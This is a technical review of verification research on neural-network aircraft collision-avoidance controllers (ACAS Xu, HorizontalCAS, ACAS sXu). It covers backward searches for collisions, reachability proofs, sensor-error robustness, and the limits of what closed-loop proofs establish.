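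The annual competition for verification tools checks the first four properties on all 45 networks and each of the others on one network, for a total of 186 problems. In 2017, some of these took days and others never finished. The organisers allowed 116 seconds per problem in 2025 and 2026, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

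Even if a tool solved all 186 problems, we would learn little about collisions. Property 1, for example, limits a score rather than the advisory the network gives. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues think it is not a good property because the limit of 1,500 reflects how the network was designed, and they suggest requiring the advisory to be "clear of conflict" instead.

Property 3 covers situations where the aircraft are at most 1,800 ft apart and closing at 1,940 ft/s or more, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the ownship less than 30 ft sideways in that time, so if the aircraft are at the same altitude, they will come within 500 ft of each other whatever the network advises.

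Collisions can also happen outside all the regions in the table. Bak and Tran published four second-by-second paths on which the ACAS Xu networks lead to an NMAC, and none of the paths enters a region any of the ten properties covers. For example, five of the properties apply only when the aircraft fly in nearly opposite directions, and none of the four paths comes within 50 degrees of that. These collisions could therefore happen even if every network had all ten properties.

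### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran found these paths by starting from the collisions and working backwards. They assumed perfect sensors, constant speeds, an intruder that flies straight, and an ownship that follows every advisory exactly and immediately. Sensor noise or a slow pilot therefore cannot explain the collisions.

The method analyses a rounded version of the system, in which the controller uses a representative point of the grid cell containing the state instead of the exact state. In the first attempt, a cell spanned 500 ft in each direction, 100 ft/s in each speed and 1.5 degrees of heading. Every state in a cell gets the same advisory, so running the network once per cell is enough and no verification tool is needed. The method works for networks of any size or type.

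The search has five steps:

1. Divide all possible collision states into small sets. Only relative positions matter, so the intruder can be at the origin, flying east. The first grid had 4 squares for the ownship's position, 11 bands for its speed, 12 for the intruder's speed and 240 for the ownship's heading. With five previous advisories, and τ either fixed at zero or counting down, this makes 1,267,200 sets.
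2. For each set, compute every state the aircraft could have been in one second earlier, given the advisory that led to the set.
3. Run the network in every grid cell that contains some of these earlier states. Since the advisory before that determines which network is in use, try all five. Keep the cells where the network gives the required advisory and discard the rest.
4. Repeat from the cells that remain. If none remain, no encounter in the rounded system leads to that set of collisions. If one of them lies entirely beyond 60,760 ft, it is a valid start, and the search has found a path to a collision.
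5. Replay the path on the original system, without rounding. If there is no collision, halve one of the grid sizes and search again.

Step 2 is exact because Bak and Tran describe both positions and velocities by their x and y components. One second of flight at a constant turn rate then multiplies the state by a fixed matrix, and the inverse matrix takes it back:

$$s_t = e^{-A_a}\, s_{t+1}$$

A_a is the matrix that describes the motion under advisory a. This calculation adds no states, whereas forward reachability analysis often has to enlarge its sets at each step.

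The altitude model shows why the search ends early for a safe controller. Suppose an encounter under the plain rule ends in a collision at h = −75 ft. The ownship could have climbed there from −50 ft, where the rule advises a climb, and before that it could have been at −25 ft, and before that at 0. But it could not have reached 0 by climbing from 25 ft, where the rule advises a descent, by descending from −25 ft, where it advises a climb, or by staying level at 0, because the rule never gives "clear of conflict". The search therefore ends three seconds before the collision, so no encounter that starts 21 seconds out can end at −75 ft.

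With a pocket of wrong advice between −110 and −90 ft, the ownship could also have reached −75 ft by descending from −100 ft, and −100 ft by climbing from −75 ft. These two steps can alternate back to τ = 21, so the search finds a starting state that leads to the collision.

Bak and Tran prove that, with finer and finer grids, the method eventually either proves the rounded system safe or finds a collision in the original system. Proving the rounded system safe does not prove the original safe, because the original's advice can vary within a cell.

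### Collisions in under a minute

Bak and Tran first searched the full range of speeds. On a machine with 128 virtual processors, the search usually found a path to a collision in less than a minute, and the original system also collided when they replayed that path.

In one example, the intruder approaches from behind at the same altitude, flying at 1,100 ft/s. The ownship flies at 114 ft/s and is already moving away from the intruder's line of flight. We calculate from the published starting values that the aircraft would pass more than 4,000 ft apart if the ownship flew straight. But the network advises "clear of conflict" for seven seconds and then a weak right turn, while the intruder is still over 50,000 ft away. It keeps the ownship turning right for 54 seconds, through almost 90 degrees and back into the intruder's path. The aircraft end up 254 ft apart.

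Safety studies often compare the number of NMACs in simulations with and without the system. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

In another example, the ownship flies at 140 ft/s and the intruder at 1,113 ft/s. The network advises a turn as soon as the intruder is within the network's range of 60,760 ft. The ownship turns right for 56 seconds, until it is flying in almost the same direction as the intruder, which comes within 309 ft of it. Bak and Tran suggest training the networks for a longer range so that they can respond earlier, and adding a "do not turn" advisory, since "clear of conflict" leaves the ownship free to turn.

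### A jump in the bearing

The bearing θ runs from −π to π, and at both ends of this range the intruder is directly behind the ownship. In a third example, with the ownship at 111 ft/s and the intruder at 390 ft/s, the network's advice is a weak left turn for 86 seconds. The intruder then crosses the line directly behind the ownship, and θ jumps from −179.3 to 179.4 degrees. In the same second, the advice changes to strong right. It remains strong right for 16 seconds, until the aircraft are 471 ft apart.

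Bak and Tran think the jump is a likely cause of the collision, a hypothesis they infer from the timing. It is plausible because training does not force a network to give matching advice at opposite ends of an input's range.

A local robustness test would miss this fault. The two directions are only 1.3 degrees apart, but their input values are almost as far apart as two bearings can be, so no small neighbourhood contains both. The network could be robust at each of them and still reverse its advice from one to the other. The ACAS sXu networks avoid this problem for the intruder's position because they take it as x and y coordinates, but their relative heading input still has such a jump.

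### The same networks at different speeds

Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next restricted the ownship to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s, while still allowing every intruder speed up to 1,200 ft/s. With a finer grid of 250 ft and 50 ft/s, they proved the rounded system safe by checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes.

They also proved it safe at 200 ft/s for the ownship and 185 ft/s for the intruder, the same speeds used in Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for HorizontalCAS. This took 61 seconds, whereas the HorizontalCAS analysis took 227 CPU-hours for smaller networks. The comparison somewhat overstates the newer method's advantage, because it ran on 128 virtual processors and its proof covers only the rounded system.

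| Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Vertical situation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–1,200 | 0–1,200 | equal altitude or τ counting down | rounded system safe |
| 200 | 185 | equal altitude or τ counting down | rounded system safe |
| 964 | 1,198 | τ = 75 s at the start | collision in original system, 498.5 ft |
| 140 | 1,113 | equal altitude | collision in original system, 309 ft |
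| 114 | 1,100 | equal altitude | collision in original system, 254 ft |
| 111 | 390 | equal altitude | collision in original system, 471 ft |

The collision at 964 ft/s falls within the collision threshold by only 1.5 ft. Bak and Tran found it after lowering the ownship's speed range to between 950 and 1,000 ft/s. In that range, the rounded system was still safe when the aircraft were at equal altitude, but not when τ was counting down. They judge from the plotted path that the aircraft could have avoided each other if the system had stopped advising a right turn in the last few seconds.

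A single score per network, such as the robust volume ratio, would not show this dependence on speed, because the same five networks, those for τ = 0, handle every equal-altitude encounter in the table, including those in the two safe rows.

### What random simulation finds

To see whether simulation would have found these collisions, Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters at equal altitude and another 100 with τ counting down. They drew the speeds and angles uniformly from the full operating range.

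At equal altitude, each batch contained 17.07 collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. In these collisions, the ownship's average speed was 133 ft/s and the intruder's was 998 ft/s. (One sentence in the paper swaps the slow and fast aircraft, but its figures and examples agree with each other.)

With τ counting down, there were seven collisions in 150 million encounters, an average of 0.07 per batch, so at least 93 of the 100 batches had none. Collisions are rarer in this case because the aircraft must also be close horizontally when they lose vertical separation.

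The simulations also missed collisions at high ownship speeds. At equal altitude, the highest ownship speed in any simulated collision was 452 ft/s, but the backward search found a collision at 882 ft/s. With τ counting down, the corresponding speeds were 343 and 964 ft/s.

None of these rates estimates the risk in flight, because speeds and angles in real encounters are not uniformly distributed. An earlier evaluation by Julian and colleagues used realistic manoeuvres and sensor noise, and put the chance of an NMAC at about one in 10,000. But the collisions in that evaluation could have come from either the noise or the system itself. Bak and Tran's examples show that the system can fail even without noise.

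Sheikhi and Bak ran a million simulations for each of their eight test problems at equal altitude. In the hardest problem, with all the speeds, positions and headings varying, 0.0008% of encounters ended in a collision when the intruder flew straight. When it turned at a constant rate, between 0.04% and 0.06% did, which is 50 to 75 times as many. (The captions describe these figures as collisions per million, but the column headings give per cent, which must be right because a million runs cannot contain 0.0008 collisions.)

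In 2023, Sheikhi and Bak thought the available tools could not produce a full proof for this problem. Rounding makes the problem more manageable, but they warn that it may not work for controllers with more inputs, since the number of grid cells grows quickly with each added input.

In *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues combine simulation with verification. They use one verification tool to find the advisories the ACAS Xu networks can give, and a second tool, Verse, to compute where the aircraft can go. Verse uses simulations to estimate how far apart nearby paths can drift, so its guarantees are probabilistic and a "safe" result has some chance of being wrong.

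### What forward analysis could settle

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) applied forward analysis to the five networks for equal altitude. The ownship flies at 700 ft/s and the intruder at 600 ft/s. The intruder can appear at any point 8,000 ft from the ownship and flies straight. The analysis follows each encounter for up to 20 seconds, including the time between decisions.

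Researchers divided the starting states into 198,764 boxes. When the proof failed for a box, they cut it into eight smaller ones and tried again, up to twice. After about 12 days, they had proved the system safe for 90.3% of the starting states.

The other 9.7% remained unresolved. Some of these encounters would end in a collision with any controller. If the intruder starts dead ahead and flies straight at the ownship, the aircraft meet after about 6 seconds. The first advisory takes effect after 1 second, and a strong turn for the remaining 5 seconds moves the ownship less than 500 ft sideways. Other cases may be unresolved because of the over-approximation. To save time, Clavière and colleagues merged boxes with the same advisory until at most five remained at each step, and a merged box also contains states the aircraft cannot reach.

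An incomplete proof can still be useful. Clavière and colleagues suggest that the aircraft could switch to a more robust controller whenever an encounter begins in a state the proof does not cover.

The proof covered only about 75% of the starts where the intruder approached from ahead on the left or right, compared with 85% to 100% elsewhere. Clavière and colleagues take this as a sign that these situations are the most critical. But the situations may just be the hardest to verify with boxes, and the later success of star sets in such encounters makes this explanation more plausible.

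Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proposed their ten closed-loop encounters as a counterpart to the ten open-loop properties. In nine of them, both aircraft fly in roughly the same direction, because air traffic rules usually assign different altitudes to aircraft flying in opposite directions. In the tenth, the aircraft start 120,000 ft apart and approach each other head-on.

Two tools, NNV and nnenum, proved these encounters safe. NNV took an average of 39 hours per encounter and nnenum less than three minutes. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how the tools divide up the starting area and calculate the aircraft's motion.

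These proofs are consistent with the collisions Bak and Tran found, because the proofs cover different situations. In the ten tests, the intruder is never more than three times as fast as the ownship, while in two of the four published collisions it is about eight times as fast in one and about ten times in the other. The tests also assume a decision once every two seconds instead of once a second.

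In two of the ten tests, NNV and nnenum predicted different flight paths. When the intruder approached from directly behind, the tools arrived at different advisories at one step. Over 1,000 simulated encounters, their predictions for the ownship's sideways position then differed by 243 ft on average, and by up to 1,100 ft. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues suspect that small numerical differences in how the tools model the aircraft's motion led to the different advisories. If so, a tiny change in the network's input was enough to send the ownship along a different path, but both tools still proved that it stayed clear of the intruder.

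## When sensor error makes robustness matter again

Most of the proofs and collisions described so far assume that the controller knows exactly where both aircraft are, so the network's advice at inputs near the true state has no effect. Real sensors measure range and bearing with some error, and the network may then act on one of these nearby inputs. Local robustness describes this situation for a single reading, but an encounter can bring a new error every second.

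### The condition with uncertain readings

Let η be the largest possible sensor error. If the true state is s, the network receives some reading z within η of s and gives the advisory N(z). The advisories that sensor error can produce at s are therefore

$$N_\eta(s) = \{\,N(z) : \|z - s\| \le \eta\,\}.$$

The error affects only measured quantities such as range and bearing. We assume that the controller knows τ and its own previous advisory exactly.

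With perfect sensors, it was enough for N(s) to be admissible at every state in the invariant set K. Now every advisory in N_η(s) has to be admissible:

$$S_0 \subseteq K, \qquad K \cap U = \varnothing, \qquad N_\eta(s) \subseteq A(s)\ \text{ for all } s \in K$$

The induction works as before. Whatever the reading, the aircraft follows an advisory from N_η(s), and every such advisory keeps the next state in K. The argument covers every sequence of errors, even one planned by an adversary who knows the true state and the network. A verification tool checking the condition has to search slightly beyond K, because a reading can lie up to η outside it.

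The condition holds at s if N(s) is admissible and the network is locally robust at s with a radius ε of at least η, because N_η(s) then contains only N(s). The condition can also hold without robustness, as long as every advisory that the error can produce is admissible.

If only one advisory is admissible at a state s, the network must give that advisory for every reading within η of s, so it has to be locally robust at s with radius η. With perfect sensors, a decision boundary could lie right at the edge of a region of such states, but with sensor error it has to be more than η away from the region.

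### A threshold of 12.5 ft

The altitude model shows how much error a simple controller can tolerate. The controller follows the plain rule, with no pockets of wrong advice, but acts on a reading of h that can be off by up to η. It can therefore climb at any true h up to η and descend at any true h above −η. Each climb or descent still changes the true h by 25 ft.

To keep the ownship near the intruder's altitude, an adversary needs a climb at some h, followed by a descent at h − 25:

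$$h \le \eta \quad\text{and}\quad h - 25 > -\eta$$

Some h satisfies both only if 25 − η is less than η, so η must be greater than 12.5 ft.

Suppose η is 13 ft and the intruder starts 12.5 ft above the ownship. If the first reading is 12.5 ft too low, the ownship climbs and h becomes −12.5. If the next reading is 13 ft too high, the ownship descends and h returns to 12.5. After 18 such errors, 3 seconds remain, and the ownship can reach a separation of only 87.5 ft. The aircraft collide even if all the remaining readings are perfect.

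If η is at most 12.5 ft, an error can cause a wrong advisory only in the first second. From h = 12.5 ft, the ownship may wrongly climb to h = −12.5 ft, but a descent from there would require an error greater than 12.5 ft, so the ownship keeps climbing and ends 512.5 ft from the intruder's altitude. If the ownship starts more than η from the intruder's altitude, it gets the correct advisory from the beginning and moves further away every second.

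The result of a local robustness test barely changes at this threshold. When ε increases from 12.5 ft to 13 ft, the share of inputs at which the rule fails the test rises from 1.25% to 1.3%, but the smallest possible final separation drops from 512.5 ft to about 12 ft.

The robustness radius can also rank starting states in the wrong order. At h = 0, even a tiny error can change the advice, so the radius is zero. But the first advisory moves the ownship 25 ft away from level, after which only an error of at least 25 ft can bring it back. At h = 12.5, the radius is 12.5 ft, and an error just above that can cause a collision.

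### Forbidding a second reversal

The adversary in this example depends on reversing the advice again and again. Suppose the controller may switch between "climb" and "descend" only once and must then keep its advice until the end. If it climbs for k seconds from a starting value h₀ and descends for the remaining 21 − k seconds, the final value is

$$h_{21} = h_0 - 25k + 25(21-k) = h_0 + 525 - 50k.$$

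The first climb requires h₀ ≤ η, and the reversal requires h₀ − 25k > −η. For η = 150 ft, these two conditions give

$$375 - 25k \;<\; h_{21} \;\le\; 675 - 50k.$$

If the reversal comes within 11 seconds, the left side is at least 100, so the aircraft do not collide. If it comes after 12 seconds or more, the left side is at least as large as the right, so no such path exists. The same holds with climbs and descents swapped. Without any reversal, the aircraft end at least 375 ft apart. The controller can therefore tolerate errors of up to 150 ft, 12 times as large as before.

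This limit is exact, because errors slightly above 150 ft can lead to a collision. For example, an intruder can start 150 ft above the ownship while readings that place the intruder too low make the ownship climb. After 12 seconds, the ownship is 150 ft above the intruder. One reading that places the intruder too high then reverses the advice to "descend", and the controller has to keep that advice for the last 9 seconds. The ownship descends 225 ft and ends 75 ft below the intruder, which counts as a collision.

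The restriction can lock in a wrong advisory. In the altitude model the intruder flies level, so with perfect sensors the controller never needs to reverse. But if the intruder changes altitude, a second reversal may be the only way to avoid a collision.

### Position error and pilot delay

Julian and Kochenderfer ran into the same problem with HorizontalCAS in 2019. They allowed the measured position to be wrong by up to 5% of the range, which is 500 ft when the intruder is 10,000 ft away. They extended each cell outwards by this amount before using ReluVal to find its possible advisories. The larger cells increased the computing time by two orders of magnitude, and the analysis could not prove the system safe.

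In many cells, the network could advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, whatever the previous advisory was. The analysis therefore could not rule out repeated reversals that ended in an NMAC. This failed proof does not mean that a real encounter would end that way. Julian and Kochenderfer suggest penalising reversals more heavily or blocking repeated ones, but they do not report testing either change against sensor error.

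Julian and Kochenderfer did test a limit on reversals in the VerticalCAS experiment described earlier, where it removed the NMACs that a three-second pilot delay had made reachable. A late pilot creates a similar mismatch, because the aircraft follows advice meant for an earlier state. Julian and Kochenderfer modelled the delay by letting the ownship follow any of the previous three advisories, and they tracked which sequences of advisories could have led to each cell. To limit reversals, the controller kept its previous advisory whenever the network called for a second reversal. They assumed that the pilot, once responding, accelerates at exactly the average rate.

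### One bad reading, random errors and planned errors

A bound on the size of each error does not restrict the order in which errors occur, and that order matters a great deal in the altitude model.

| Sensor error in the altitude model | Largest error without a collision |
|---|---|
| One wrong reading, all others exact | no limit |
| The same offset in every reading | 425 ft |
| Any sequence, second reversal forbidden | 150 ft |
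| Any sequence | 12.5 ft |

One wrong reading, however large, causes at most one wrong advisory and reduces the final separation by at most 50 ft, leaving at least 475 ft. A constant offset only moves the decision boundary. If every reading is 400 ft too high, the controller climbs only when h is −400 ft or less, but its advisory then stays the same, and the aircraft still end at least 125 ft apart. Even with errors of unlimited size, an adversary needs at least nine wrong advisories to cause a collision.

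Random errors rarely follow the worst sequence. With η = 13 ft and errors spread evenly between −13 and 13 ft, the chance of a wrong advisory at h = 12.5 or h = −12.5 is 1 in 52. A collision from h = 12.5 requires 18 wrong advisories in a row. If the errors are independent, the probability is about 1 in 8 × 10³⁰, so no feasible number of simulations would reveal the collision. The system is therefore extremely safe against this kind of noise, even though an adversary who chooses the errors could cause a collision.

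Each kind of error calls for a different measure. Checking local robustness with ε = η shows whether the worst single error can change the advice at a given state. For random errors, the relevant measure is the probability that the advice changes. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* computes bounds on the probability of each advisory. *Symbolic Parallel Adaptive Importance Sampling for Probabilistic Program Analysis* (2020) estimates a related quantity, the probability that random inputs produce one particular pattern of active ReLUs, but its test network had a single hidden layer of five units.

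These probabilities still describe only one evaluation of the network. To calculate the probability of a collision, we also need to know how the errors depend on each other over time and what the aircraft does after each one. If the sequence of errors is planned, we need to analyze the whole control loop.

Sensor error is a reason to reconsider the adversarial inputs found by Gopinath and colleagues. The system's experts dismissed these as border cases, which is reasonable if an aircraft crosses a border only once. But near a border, small sensor errors can change the advice repeatedly.

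### Searching for the least error that causes a collision

We can also look for the smallest η that makes a collision possible. *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems* (Krish, Mata and colleagues, 2024) introduced a search that finds this value from a given starting state. The search measures the error in each input as a share of that input's range, takes the largest share at each step, and scores the path by its worst step. A path with a 1% error at every step therefore gets the same score as a path with a single 1% error.

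The search builds a tree of possible encounters:

1. Start with the given state and list every advisory the network could give there.
2. For each advisory, use a verification tool to find the smallest error that would produce it. The advisory the network gives at the true state needs no error.
3. Among all the states not yet explored, move to the one whose advisory needs the least error.
4. Repeat from the new state until a path reaches a collision.

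The first path to reach a collision needs the least error, because the search would have explored every step of a lower-scoring path earlier. If the search stops before it finds a collision, the system can tolerate the error level reached so far. The result is accurate to within the tolerance used in step 2, which was 0.01% of each input's range.

In the altitude model, this search would give 25 ft for an encounter that starts at h = 0, and 12.5 ft for one that starts at h = 12.5. Finding the weakest point of the whole system also requires searching over starting states. Krish and colleagues used a method that picks each new state based on earlier results. This method can miss the weakest state, so the guarantee applies to each state examined, not to the whole system.

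For the ACAS Xu networks, Krish and colleagues fixed both speeds and searched backwards from collisions, since there are far fewer collision states than possible starts. They counted a path as having a safe beginning once it contained two "clear of conflict" advisories in a row. They ran the search forwards on three other controllers, which were designed to bring an aircraft back into formation, balance a pole on a moving cart, and land a spacecraft in a simple simulation. They report the following minimum errors, leaving out starts from which the controller fails without any error.

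| System | Smallest error found, as a share of each input's range |
|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 0.6% |
| Aircraft rejoining a formation | 7.2% |
| Pole on a cart | 1.6% |
| Spacecraft landing | 0.1% |

For ACAS Xu, the smallest error corresponds to about 385 ft of range and 2.3 degrees in both bearing and relative heading. The network is most sensitive to bearing. An error of up to 4.96 degrees in bearing alone was enough for a collision, while collisions with an exact bearing required much larger errors in the other inputs.

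An error of 5% of the range, as in the HorizontalCAS experiment, can shift the bearing by almost 3 degrees if the error is perpendicular to the line of sight. The comparison suggests that HorizontalCAS may have a real weakness, but does not establish this, because the two systems use different networks.

An error at a single step did not cause a failure in any of the four systems. Most of the ACAS Xu collisions required errors at more than 75% of the steps, and the largest error tended to come near the end. This matches the altitude model, where one bad reading is harmless but a sustained sequence can be dangerous. A sensor fault that lasts for many seconds may therefore deserve more attention than an isolated large error, although its danger also depends on the direction of the error at each step.

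The pole-balancing task allowed a comparison with three existing attack methods, none of which guarantees finding the smallest error that causes failure. From a start where the search found a minimum of 1.6%, an attack using a specially trained network first succeeded at 1.65% and succeeded every time at 2.5%. The other two needed at least 13.2% and 14.7%. Testing with only those two would have made the controller appear to tolerate about eight times as much error as it does.

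The minimum for pole balancing applies only to paths of at most 15 steps, and a longer path might need less error. The method also requires a controller with a small set of possible commands, because the tree grows with each one. For the formation task, Krish and colleagues had to replace the controller's continuous commands with 16 fixed ones. When they applied the resulting errors to the original controller, the aircraft came closer together but did not collide.

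### Proofs for every sequence of errors

The least-error search examines one starting point at a time, but a safety proof has to cover all of them. *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Weng and Daniel, 2019) proved limits that hold indefinitely for any bounded errors at every step. The method first assumes that the readings stay within certain bounds, and uses a verification tool to find the strongest commands the network can give for such readings. It then calculates how far those commands and the errors could drive the system. If the readings would still lie within the assumed bounds, those bounds define an invariant set.

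An older approach limits how fast the network's output can change as its input changes, similar to the condition on smooth scores. It does not work for a controller that switches abruptly between turns, because the command jumps at the boundary. The method used by Wang and colleagues does not have this restriction, and its result on a pole-balancing task was five times better. An attack they constructed also exposed failures that exhaustive random simulation had missed. Their theorem assumes a linear model of the controlled system plus a bounded modelling error, so applying it to turning aircraft would mean treating the curvature of the flight paths as part of that error.

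Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, avoid the need for a linear model. Hamilton-Jacobi analysis assigns each state a value that measures how close the system could come to failure from there. Let ℓ(s) be positive outside the failure states and zero or negative inside them. For a fixed controller and a period ending at time T, the value is

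$$V(s,t) = \min_{e}\ \min_{t \le r \le T} \ell(s_r),$$

where e is a whole sequence of sensor errors, each at most η, and s_r is the state at time r. If V is positive, no permitted sequence of errors leads to failure before T. A computer calculates V on a grid, working backwards from T. At every grid point, it needs the error that makes V fall fastest:

$$H = \min_{\|e\| \le \eta} \nabla V(s,t) \cdot f(s, N(s+e))$$

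Here f is the rate at which the state changes instead of the state one second later, and e is the error at that moment. For a simple controller, the calculation can find this minimum exactly and also produce the worst sequence of errors as a counterexample. For a neural network, Lin and colleagues use a verification tool to bound the commands the network can give within η of s, and assume the worst command within those bounds. The result is still sound but may count some safe states as unsafe.

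The first test was an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s, which must stay within 10 m of the runway's centreline. A network estimates its position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula uses these estimates to steer. The analysis proved the aircraft safe for 20 seconds if the network's errors stayed within certain bounds. On a test set of simulated images, 99.68% of errors did, and about one in 300 was larger. If the aircraft used one image per second and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one larger error in 20 seconds would be about 6%. A single larger error would not necessarily push the aircraft off the runway, but the proof would no longer apply.

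The second test used a rover steering around obstacles in the dark, where its position error grows until it turns on its lights. For one of its controllers, Lin and colleagues compared the analysis with 10,000 random simulations from each grid point. The simulations missed many unsafe states, and their results had settled after a tenth of the runs, so moderately more runs would probably have changed little. Randomly sampled errors mostly cancel out in part, so the simulations rarely produce the worst sequence, in which the errors keep pushing the rover the same way.

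Lin and colleagues also compared their method with NNV 2.0, a newer version of one of the tools that verified the ten ACAS Xu encounters. On a simplified rover problem, both methods computed the states from which a collision might occur. NNV's set was 1.9 times as large for a period of 0.5 seconds and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. NNV enclosed its set in a new box at every step, so the excess accumulated. The smaller sets are not exact either, because both methods relied on approximate bounds for the network.

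The grid limits the method to systems with few state variables. The taxiing and rover problems each had three. HorizontalCAS at fixed speeds also has three continuous variables, plus τ and the previous advisory, so a similar analysis may be feasible. It would have to keep the advisories separate, because bounds that contain both strong left and strong right would also include every turn rate in between.

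## What a closed-loop proof establishes and what it leaves open

A closed-loop proof establishes a conditional statement. If T is the last second that the analysis covers, the statement has the form

$$s_0 \in S_0,\quad w_t \in W,\quad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, N(s_t), w_t)\ \text{ for all } t < T \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; s_t \notin U\ \text{ for all } t \le T.$$

The proof shows that no NMAC occurs in the first T seconds if the encounter begins in an allowed state, the disturbances stay within their limits, the aircraft move as the model f describes, and the ownship follows the advisories of this particular network. T can be infinite if the analysis has found an invariant set. The proof does not apply to a real encounter that breaks any of these conditions.

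The conditions of the ACAS sXu proof with δ = 0 include exact speeds (186 and 142 ft/s), exact turns, perfect sensors, an immediate response to every advisory, and an intruder that never turns. No real flight meets all of these precisely, so the proof's usefulness depends on what happens when they are not met.

### Conditions on the flight

Of the proof's conditions, fixed speed has the best-documented failure, since the ACAS Xu networks in their rounded form are safe at some speeds and cause collisions at others. Christensen and colleagues point out that the open-source version of HorizontalCAS has one speed for each aircraft, whereas the ACAS Xu standard covers every speed from 0 to 600 knots (about 1,010 ft/s). HorizontalCAS also ignores intruders more than 56,000 ft away, while the standard requires surveillance out to about 85,000 ft for head-on encounters. An aircraft that starts at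 the modeled speed but slows down during the encounter also falls outside the model.

Most of the proofs also assume that the intruder flies straight or level. In the altitude model, an intruder that can climb at 25 ft per second can match every climb of the ownship, so an encounter that starts at h = 0 stays there until the collision. In the horizontal plane, suppose the intruder is faster than the ownship and always points its nose at it. The best the ownship can do is fly directly away, so the range ρ shrinks at a rate of at least the difference in speed:

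$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} \le v_{\text{own}} - v_{\text{int}} < 0$$

Every safety proof limits what the intruder can do, because a faster intruder that can turn quickly enough will reach the ownship whatever the ownship's controller does. For example, an intruder flying at 1,100 ft/s that starts 60,760 ft from an ownship flying at 200 ft/s comes within 500 ft of it after at most 67 seconds, provided the intruder can keep pointing at the ownship. A fast aircraft with a wide turning circle may overshoot, and a more agile ownship could then escape. Bak and Tran simply state that a system can clearly be unsafe against a faster intruder that manoeuvres with hostile intent.

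An advisory can be admissible against each of two intruders separately and still not prevent a collision when both are present. Suppose, in the altitude model, that 4 seconds remain, with one intruder 50 ft above the ownship and another 50 ft below. All three advisories are admissible against either intruder alone. But a collision is unavoidable, because the ownship must change its altitude by 150 ft to end at least 100 ft from both, and it can manage only 100 ft. A proof for two intruders therefore needs an invariant set for all three aircraft together, which adds several dimensions to the state.

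The controller also chooses advisories differently when there are two intruders. Katz and colleagues describe ACAS X as finding each advisory's worst score against any intruder, then picking the advisory whose worst score is highest. Suppose that against an intruder on the left, a left turn scores −10, clear of conflict −4 and a right turn −1, and that the scores for the two turns are swapped against an intruder on the right. The worst scores are then −10, −4 and −10, so the system advises "clear of conflict", although it would advise a turn for either intruder alone. The proofs cover only the case where the controller picks the advisory that scores best against a single intruder.

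Even with one intruder, online costs or coordination can lead the aircraft to fly an advisory other than the network's best-scoring one. In coordination, the system on one aircraft sends the other a message such as "do not turn left", and the receiving system then heavily penalises left turns. A proof about the network's own choice does not cover a controller that modifies that choice afterwards.

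Pilots may not follow an advisory, or may follow it late. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the pilots of one followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with their TCAS advisory. Pilot procedures now give the advisory priority, and controllers must stop giving separation instructions to an aircraft once they know it is responding to an advisory. Late responses are more common than refusals and easier to model. The decision process behind ACAS X models the pilot's delay with a geometric distribution, which gives every delay, however long, a nonzero probability, so a worst-case proof has to cut the distribution off at some maximum delay.

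Some analyses check for an NMAC only once a second. Any moment between checks is at most half a second from the nearest one, and the range cannot change faster than the sum of the two speeds. If the aircraft are at least d apart at every check, they are always at least

$$d - \tfrac{1}{2}(v_{\text{own}} + v_{\text{int}})$$

apart. At the ACAS sXu speeds, a separation of 1,000 ft at every check leaves at least 836 ft in between, so no NMAC can slip through. The result that Bak and Tran obtained for fast ownships includes pairs of aircraft closing at 2,400 ft/s. There, the aircraft would have to be 1,700 ft apart at every check to rule out an NMAC in between, but the proof gives only 500 ft.

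Finally, a proof with a finite T does not cover what happens after T. The 20 seconds that Clavière and colleagues analysed, for example, may end while the aircraft are still converging. Even a proof for all time assumes that the network stays in control. Katz and colleagues point out that unmanned aircraft may need automated ways to return to their original path without creating new conflicts. Once other software starts that return, the proof no longer applies unless the aircraft are in one of the initial states that the analysis covers.

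### From the model to the software

A proof can also fail to apply because the software on the aircraft differs from the controller in the analysis. Bak and Tran's safety proofs are for a version of the controller that rounds its inputs. Rounding can hide unsafe behavior in the original controller, as it does in the altitude model. If the controller rounds h to the midpoint of a 50 ft cell, it never uses the wrong advice between −110 and −90 ft, because that range lies between the midpoints −125 and −75. The rounded controller therefore behaves exactly like the plain rule and is safe, while the original controller causes a collision from 3.5% of starts.

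The remedy is to fly the version of the controller that the proof covers, which rounds its inputs. Bak and Tran suggest building this rounding into the product, which would then behave like a large lookup table, and they think this could be attractive for certification. Rounding usually reduces performance slightly, because the controller can no longer distinguish between states in the same cell.

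Computer arithmetic leaves a subtler gap. Most verification tools treat the network's weights and scores as real numbers, but the aircraft's computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation. The result can then depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting first gives 1. A network adds many products, and different processors and software libraries may add them in different orders.

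These errors are usually tiny, but the difference between two scores near a decision boundary can be tiny too. Jia and Rinard (2020) documented failures of this kind in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They efficiently found inputs for which a verification tool's robustness claims about a trained network were false, even though the tool was "complete", meaning that it should always settle a claim one way or the other. They also constructed networks, choosing both architecture and weights, for which a second, incomplete tool gave wrong results. Both cases concern open-loop properties, not proofs that aircraft stay apart, but the closed-loop proofs rely on the same kind of tool to find the advisories in each cell.

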